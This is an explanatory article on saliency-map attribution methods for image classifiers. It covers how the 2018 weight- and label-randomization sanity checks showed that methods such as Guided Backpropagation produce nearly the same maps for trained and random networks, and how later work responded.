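# How randomization tests of saliency maps changed the evaluation of explainable AI

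## Saliency maps and how they were judged before 2018

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, meant to show how much each mattered to a neural network's output. It usually appears as a heat map laid over the image, bright in the areas the network supposedly relied on and dark elsewhere. Saliency maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to work out why trained models give the outputs they do. Researchers also compute such scores for text and DNA sequences, but most of the early work concerned images.

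Researchers changed how they judged these maps after *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular methods produce almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Several of those methods had been in use for years, and their inventors had published evidence supporting them.

### What a classifier outputs and what a map adds

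An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the results. Most units then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

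*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used a photograph of a dog and a cat. A classifier gives this photograph one score for "boxer" and another for "tiger cat", but neither score shows where in the image the evidence is. A saliency map should show this. The map for "tiger cat" should highlight the cat, perhaps its stripes in particular, and the map for "boxer" should highlight the dog. Each map is therefore specific to one image and one class.

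### Seven attribution methods

An attribution method is a procedure that produces such a map. The simplest is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers. They began with a linear model. If a class score is just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight tells you how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

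$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient measures how much the class score would change if the corresponding pixel changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training, gives all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

Gradient maps look noisy, and they have a more basic defect called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns no importance to the only input, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output.

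Gradient times input multiplies the two arrays entry by entry:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Maps of this product are sharper than maps of the gradient alone, though some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. It also noted that a pixel with the value zero is always zero in the product, so if zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

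Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

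In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

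SmoothGrad attacks the noise instead. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be the input gradient or another method. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the pictures beyond about 50 copies.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal passes through a ReLU only if that unit was active when the network processed the image. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also set negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so that only signals that increase the chosen output reach the pixels. The result is no longer a true gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues called it an "imputed" version of one.

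Grad-CAM stays away from the pixels and works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$ called feature maps, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, then adds the grids up with those weights and drops whatever is negative:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

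For VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph. The grid is fine enough to locate the cat but too coarse to show its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the stretched grid, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, Guided Backpropagation alone produced nearly identical maps for the two classes, and multiplying by the Grad-CAM grid makes them distinct.

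### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Selvaraju and colleagues defined the faithfulness of a visualization as "its ability to accurately explain the function learned by the model". Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A saliency map can be faithful to the model without looking plausible to people, and the reverse is also possible. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier highlights the snow and so looks wrong, while a map that highlights the animal looks right but misleads the reader about how the classifier works.

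*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a subtler failure with a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it doesn't show why the digit is a 3 and not an 8. The useful evidence includes the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

People can judge whether a saliency map is plausible by looking at it, but directly checking whether it is faithful would require already knowing how the network reached its decision, which is what people wanted the map to show.

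### How researchers defended a new method

Before 2018, researchers mostly evaluated a new saliency method by printing its maps beside those of older methods for readers to compare. Springenberg and colleagues recommended Guided Backpropagation because it gave sharper images of the relevant regions, and Shrikumar and colleagues also relied partly on a side-by-side figure. Smilkov and colleagues followed earlier work in judging maps by eye because there was no ground truth. They looked for visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background, and for discriminativity, meaning that in an image of a monkey and a spoon, the map for the monkey highlights the monkey rather than the spoon. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

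Visual coherence is a test of whether a map looks plausible. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the scattered bright pixels in a gradient map might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing them away makes the map worse. They also found that display choices, such as taking absolute values or capping the brightest 1% of pixels, can strongly affect how a map looks. Discriminativity is more informative, because a method that produces the same map for every class cannot explain any one of them.

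Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. In another study, 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favored the more accurate network by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. This study assessed the model more directly than judging maps by their appearance does, but the two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, also had different architectures, so the raters may have been responding to that difference rather than to anything the networks had learned.

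Localization offered a more objective score. Many image datasets include hand-drawn boxes around objects, so researchers can check whether a map's bright area falls inside the box. Simonyan and colleagues turned gradient maps into boxes and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, was trained on location data. On a later version of the task, Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the input gradient, both on VGG-16.

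A good localization score shows that a map contains information about where the object is, but not that the network used that information. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that context can contribute to a prediction. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. Scoring the map against a box around the butterfly counts the leaf pixels as errors even if the network relied on them. A map can also score fairly well without using the network at all. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) reported a segmentation experiment that included a fixed blur, the same for every image, in place of a saliency map. After a standard step that snaps the outline to colors in the photograph, the blur's overlap with the true object was 46%, compared with 57% for gradient maps from AlexNet and 48% for maps from the deconvolutional network, an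 older relative of Guided Backpropagation.

Deletion tests do check a map against the network's output. They developed from occlusion, in which the experimenter covers parts of an image and observes the classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which parts of a scene mattered for classification. Samek and colleagues, who believed they were the first to ask how to evaluate heat maps objectively, turned a similar idea into a test of the map. In the procedure described in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the experimenter removes or replaces pixels in the order the map ranks them, most relevant first, and plots the prediction after each step. The map's score is the area between the original prediction and the resulting curve. If the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels the network depends on, the curve should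 fall quickly.

Deletion was the closest thing to a faithfulness test in this period, but it has a confound. Images with parts removed are unlike those the network was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the score may drop for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in 2024. Deletion can compare maps of the same network under the same kind of damage, but a steep drop in the score does not prove that a map is right.

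Selvaraju and colleagues instead used occlusion maps as a reference. Over 2,510 images, they computed the rank correlation between each method's maps and the occlusion maps. Rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two maps order the parts of an image. Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.261, Grad-CAM 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. They concluded that their maps were more faithful than the alternatives. However, all three correlations are weak, and any map that finds the object should partly agree with the occlusion map, because covering the object usually lowers its score. Guided Grad-CAM, which scored highest, later failed the 2018 randomization tests.

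Sundararajan and colleagues turned from experiments of this kind to axioms. They wrote that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the images from faults in the model or the attribution method. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an image and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive some credit. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input. Guided Backpropagation violates sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms. Axioms can rule out a method without any ground truth, but a method that satisfies them may still give unhelpful maps. Integrated Gradients also leaves the choice of baseline to the user.

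### Warnings from 2016 and 2017

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked whether a map depends on the neuron it is supposed to explain. Methods based on a backward pass use both the output neuron the user chooses, for example the one for "tiger cat", and a record of the forward pass. The record contains which ReLUs were active and which positions held the values kept by each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. They held this record fixed and changed the neuron, using first the most active neuron, then another chosen at random, then a random mixture of all of them.

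Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the maps barely changed when they selected a different neuron, particularly in the deepest layers. This was true of the deconvolutional network, the input gradient and a hybrid that handles ReLUs the way Guided Backpropagation does. The gradient and the hybrid picked out foreground objects, but these were whatever objects the network had detected, regardless of the class the user asked about. Most of the picture came from the record of the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such maps are poor descriptions of individual neurons, though their evidence on this point was mainly visual and came from a few representative images. They also included a map made with random filter weights to show that the spatial extent of the response comes from the architecture and not from training, but they did not develop this into a test.

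Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that the network could not notice. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with a constant $m$ added to every image. A first-layer unit computes $w^T x + b$. Replacing its bias $b$ with $b - w^T m$ cancels the shift exactly:

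$$w^T(x + m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b$$

The two networks are identical from there on, with the same weights, predictions and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should therefore produce the same map for both, a requirement they called input invariance.

The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test of input invariance, which requires a saliency map to stay the same when the input is shifted by a constant and the network's biases are adjusted to cancel the shift. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by the shifted image. With a shift of −1, the black background goes from 0 to −1 and white strokes go from 1 to 0, so the strokes disappear from the map and the background appears in it. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on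 the method it smoothed.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. Kindermans and colleagues then took a hand-drawn cat and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input display it, limiting the shift so that the digit in the image stayed visible. The cat appeared as the explanation for the digit in the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

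How much this counts against Integrated Gradients depends on how one interprets the baseline. An all-zero baseline is black before the shift of −1 and white after it, so the two maps compare the image with different references. If the user shifts the baseline along with the images, the formula gives identical maps. Kindermans and colleagues noted that suitable normalization of the data would make many of the methods robust to this transformation, though not to every possible one. In practice, a user may be unable to tell which baseline is appropriate, especially for audio or text, where users can't check a map by looking for a recognizable object.

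Guided Backpropagation passed this test because the two networks had the same weights. Julius Adebayo and Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper, whose test changed the weights.

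## The 2018 randomization tests and what they found

No one knows what the correct saliency map for a large network looks like, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for a trained network with those for a second network they made, which had learned nothing useful about the images. They applied the same attribution method to both. If the maps look the same, they can't be showing anything that only the trained network has learned. The idea comes from statistics, where a randomization test compares a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data.

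Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights in one test and its training labels in the other.

### Randomizing the weights

For a linear model, the input gradient is the array of weights $w$, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues argued that maps for deep networks should also depend on the weights, at least if people want to use them for debugging.

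The weight randomization test compares two saliency maps for the same image, one computed from a trained network and the other computed after some or all of the network's weights have been replaced with random numbers. The test has three versions. Complete randomization replaces every weight, which leaves an untrained network with the same architecture. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at a time, computing a new map at each step, until no trained weights remain. Independent randomization replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

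Even the first step of the cascade ruins the classifier. Each class score is a weighted sum of features from the layer below, so randomizing the weights turns the score for "junco", a small bird, into a random mixture of features that aren't specific to juncos. This resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's random mixture of neurons. Later steps also destroy the features themselves.

The main model in the tests was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Adebayo and colleagues used a publicly available copy that ranked the correct class among its top five for 93.9% of test images. Inception v3 consists largely of blocks of filters, and they randomized it block by block in 17 steps, replacing the biases and normalization variables along with the filter weights. They also trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, which contains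 handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the fully connected network reached 98.7%.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Adebayo and colleagues how much their result depended on the way they drew the random weights. They had used a truncated normal distribution, and the results were the same when they repeated the tests with a uniform one.

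### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps numerically and by eye. For the visual comparison, they displayed each map in two ways. An absolute-value display shows only the size of each pixel's score, so a strongly negative pixel looks the same as a strongly positive one. A diverging display uses different colors for positive and negative scores.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four numerical measures. Two were rank correlations, one computed on the absolute values of the scores and the other on the signed scores. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images within small windows. The fourth was the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record the directions of the edges in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. The gradients here are changes in brightness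 across the map, not gradients of the class score. The team used SSIM and HOGs only for ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs better than digits on a black background.

To check that a high score was meaningful, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. For the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero therefore indicates that two maps share some structure, but that structure could come from the photograph rather than the network. They set no threshold for how different two maps must be. They expected a sound method's maps to "differ substantially" and judged each case by both how the maps looked and the measures.

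### Which methods passed the weight test

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network from the top down. The evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, though, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have failed too.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the tests. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these methods did not change however much of the network they randomized, for every architecture and dataset they tried. Randomizing single layers gave much the same result. One of their examples was a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. On the X-ray they displayed, the Guided Backpropagation map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely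 random weights, so a doctor could not have told from either map whether the network had been trained.

The claim that these maps never change was too strong. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in an erratum in their code repository that Guided Backpropagation is not completely invariant. It is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, so the map is not independent of the model. The researchers maintained that their findings stand. Much of the practical problem remains, because the higher layers combine simple features into evidence for one class or another, and a map that is insensitive to those layers can't explain why the network classified a bird as a junco rather than another species.

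Other researchers have reproduced the insensitivity to higher layers. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) repeated the cascading test on a chest X-ray classifier and found that Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps even when a significant fraction of the model had random weights. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gave a theoretical reason to expect this by showing that Guided Backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image.

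The evidence on Guided Grad-CAM was less clear. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. Parts of the Guided Grad-CAM maps should have been blank, because the Grad-CAM grid was zero there. The reviewer also asked whether Guided Backpropagation had been implemented correctly. The published version kept its conclusion about both methods. That conclusion is at least plausible for Guided Grad-CAM, since all of the fine detail in its maps comes from Guided Backpropagation.

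### Scrambled signs

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After randomizing the weights in several blocks of Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of the junco in both maps. The maps also remained similar to the originals as measured by SSIM, HOGs and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

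An example with four pixels shows how the two rank correlations can disagree. Suppose that a method gives the scores (0.9, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1) for the trained network and (−0.8, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the randomized one. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ pixels without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$.

| Pixel | Trained | Randomized | Rank by absolute value, trained / randomized | Rank by signed value, trained / randomized |
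|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 |

On absolute values, every pixel has the same rank in both maps, so all the rank differences are zero and $\rho = 1$. On signed values, the differences are −3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. Absolute-value heat maps of the two networks would show the pixels in the same order of brightness, even though the pixel that counts most strongly for the class in the trained network counts most strongly against it in the randomized one.

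Real maps behave like this because both methods multiply by the input. In the linear model, the gradient is $w$, so if the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise. With baseline $x'$, Integrated Gradients gives $(x - x') \odot w$, which for a black baseline is the photograph multiplied by noise. The noise flips some of the signs, but bright pixels still tend to get scores of larger magnitude than dark ones. To see how strong this effect is, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by two unrelated random arrays $u$ and $v$ and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. They found that the photograph dominated the product even when the random array changed drastically.

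In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the multiplier from Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third step of the cascade onward, while the maps with it still resembled the image. SSIM was almost half as high without the multiplier. The effect also depended on the type of data. On a language model trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed after randomization. Such a model takes in each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list to get one score per word, which probably canceled out much of the multiplier's effect.

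At first, Adebayo and colleagues did not distinguish between the two rank correlations. Earlier in 2018, in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, four of them described an early version of the weight test that used 200 images per dataset. They concluded that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. They included the input gradient in this conclusion, though it later passed the test.

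Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who co-invented Integrated Gradients, responded to the workshop paper by objecting that two choices in its analysis had produced the result for their method. The analysis took absolute values before computing the correlation, and it included pixels that are guaranteed to score zero. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings, which raises the correlation. Sundararajan and Taly illustrated this with two random positive arrays the size of an MNIST image. When half of the positions were zero in both arrays, the rank correlation was above 0.8.

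They then repeated the cascade on a small MNIST network and averaged over 50 images. When they used absolute values and only the nonblack pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after the first step and leveled off at about 0.4. That is roughly the correlation expected between two maps that share only the image. When they multiplied an image by two sets of random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even when they included the black pixels.

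Sundararajan and Taly said they had not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy. They also studied just one method on one dataset. Adebayo and colleagues took their points into account in the published version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they reported both rank correlations, used both kinds of display, and described Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as cases where visual inspection and rank correlation gave different results.

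How serious this is for Integrated Gradients depends on whether a program uses the signed scores or a person looks at the map. Randomizing the network changes the signed scores completely. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincided, so by this measure Integrated Gradients did as well as the plain gradient, which passed. But most people look at the picture, and with the usual absolute-value heat map they could mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people use the visualizations rather than the numbers, and recommended displaying positive and negative scores separately.

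### Shuffling the labels

A saliency map could also be sensitive to a trained network's weights in a way that has little to do with the task. The label randomization test checks whether the map depends on the relationship between images and labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans whose diagnoses are assigned at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have revealed anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

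For this test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a network with the usual architecture on the shuffled data. The network had no general pattern to learn, but large networks can memorize random labels, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. Adebayo's team trained the network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled training labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. The team then compared its saliency maps with those from a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both. They ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST but not on ImageNet.

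The results mostly matched those of the weight test. Maps from the input gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation's map changed visibly this time, but for the network trained on shuffled labels it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an observer could easily have accepted it as an explanation. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign. The digit remained clearly visible in them, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

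A failure is harder to interpret here than in the weight test. A network that has memorized its training images isn't random, and it needs features that distinguish one image from another. One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the same features could help a network both memorize an image and classify it. The strokes of a handwritten 0, for example, are useful for both, so two faithful maps might highlight the same pixels even though the networks learned different things. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps and, after reading the authors' response, still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of this test.

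### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data or classifier, so changing a network or its labels cannot affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar, as measured by SSIM.

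The comparison with an edge detector helps explain why people had trusted these maps. In a photograph of a bird, the strongest edges often follow the bird's outline. Someone who sees that outline in a heat map, and knows that the network answered "junco", is likely to conclude that the network relied on the bird. The edge detector's output could lead them to the same conclusion, even though it is produced without the network.

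To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides a filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

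$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\, w_{pq}$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area of the image, the nine units all receive the same input, so they are either all active or all inactive. The gradient then has the same value across the whole area, either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient usually takes a different value and the edge appears in the map. None of this requires trained weights, so a random filter also produces a map with visible edges.

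Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in networks with many layers, but they did not prove it. Reviewers were not entirely persuaded by the edge detector argument. One called the analysis of the convolutional layer "rather hand wavy". Another observed that a network with one convolutional layer is itself a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a faithful explanation of it should perhaps contain edges. A third noted that neural networks process edges and shapes anyway, which makes some resemblance unsurprising. These objections to the comparison are reasonable if it is taken alone, because an edge-like map could be faithful to a network that relies on edges. The case against Guided Backpropagation is stronger because its maps also stayed nearly the same after the network's higher layers were randomized.

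### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues used the term invariance for a change to the model or data that does not alter a method's maps. Every attribution method has some invariances, and many are harmless. Kindermans and colleagues had even required one, input invariance. An invariance becomes a problem when the user's task depends on what changed.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests can't support tasks that require explanations faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. The tasks they mentioned were debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, and explaining which relationships between inputs and outputs a model has learned. In the case of debugging, suppose an engineer has two copies of a classifier, one with a fault in its upper layers. If an attribution method gives the same maps for both copies, the engineer can't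 use it to find out which one is faulty, no matter how sharp the maps are or how well they outline the object.

A method that fails the tests may still be useful for a task that doesn't depend on training. Even before training, a convolutional network processes images in a structured way, because its architecture applies the same small filters across the whole image. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cited an experiment in which features from a small convolutional network with random weights were enough to classify MNIST digits with 2% error. A map that ignores the weights could therefore contain information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues recommended using such maps only where knowledge of the architecture alone would be enough for a useful explanation. Most users of saliency maps want to know about a particular trained model, so this exception doesn't help them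 much.

Passing the tests, however, proves very little. Imagine a program that adds up all of a network's weights, seeds a random number generator with the total and outputs the resulting noise as a saliency map. Changing the weights or retraining on shuffled labels would give completely different noise, so the program would pass both tests even though its maps explain nothing. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The conference reviewers took the same view in 2018. One wrote that the approach could identify bad explanations but not really good ones, and that optimizing for it would not get the field much further.

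Later critics also questioned how conclusive a failed randomization test is. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the tasks in the original experiments confound the results. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that methods with poor randomization scores can do well in occlusion tests, as reported in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*.

Another reviewer had complained that the submission didn't say which methods people should use. The published version states which methods passed and which failed but doesn't recommend any. Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests as checks to run before using a method in practice or while designing a new one. They hoped the paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

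## Which attribution methods gained and lost standing

Textbooks have repeated the results of Adebayo and colleagues as a list of passes and failures, although the researchers did not set out to rank attribution methods. Guided Backpropagation became the usual example of a failure, but the software libraries Captum and Xplique still include it, and their documentation of the method doesn't mention the result. Grad-CAM, which passed, dominates in two areas of medical imaging where literature reviewers have counted the methods used, though there is little evidence that researchers chose it because of the tests.

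### How surveys and textbooks describe Guided Backpropagation

Before the tests, Guided Backpropagation had users outside machine learning. Adebayo and colleagues cited an ultrasound shadow-detection system that included it. People liked its clean pictures, and some surveys kept describing them that way after the tests. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that discarding negative gradients leaves fewer pixels with high scores, which makes the map slightly sharper than a plain gradient map.

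Later accounts are harsher. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". In 2024, Wang and colleagues warned that Guided Backpropagation can also do well on localization tests without showing what caused a classifier's error. If a classifier that relies on snow mistakes a husky for a wolf, Guided Backpropagation may still highlight the husky, because it partly reproduces the input image. Sarpong and Commey use Guided Backpropagation as their example of a sanity-check failure, which they attribute to its modified backward pass.

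Textbooks for practitioners differ in what they teach. The *Saliency Maps* chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports which methods passed and failed the 2018 tests. It has no separate section on Guided Backpropagation, and its worked examples use the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Molnar has little confidence in these either. When the network classified a photograph of a greyhound with a book as a greyhound, Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Molnar also cites a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that measures for evaluating saliency maps are themselves inconsistent. Manning's *Saliency mapping*, a chapter built around breast cancer detection, still teaches both methods that failed, along with their weaknesses and how to run sanity checks on them.

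### Why the failure was not an accident

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel analyzed a small network with one convolutional layer of $N$ random filters. Take a small patch $y$ of the image. Each filter $w_i$ that responds to the patch has a weight $v_i$ connecting it to the class score. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so up to a scaling factor the patch contributes this to the map:

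$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that respond to the patch $y$ all have a positive component along it. When $N$ is large, their other components cancel and their average points along $y$. The map therefore reproduces the patch, whichever class the user asks about. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the sum averages out to noise. For 3 by 3 filters on a color image, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand filters would be needed to bring the error below 0.1.

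Guided Backpropagation reproduces only part of the image when applied to a trained network, because the network's convolutional filters block patches that lack the patterns they respond to. Calling the method an edge detector is therefore a simplification. But its map contains very little information about why the network preferred one class to another. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomized the layers above them, and the map hardly changed. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

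Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in other methods that modify the backward pass. Several of these methods start from the class score and pass only positive relevance down through the network. At each layer, they multiply the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ that has no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$, this gives

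$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v \approx c\,(\gamma^T v) = \lambda c$$

where $\lambda$ is a single number. The last layers decide which class wins, but here they can only change the scale of the map, and the usual normalization removes the scale. In convolutional layers the convergence is slower and partly local, so the effect is weaker there.

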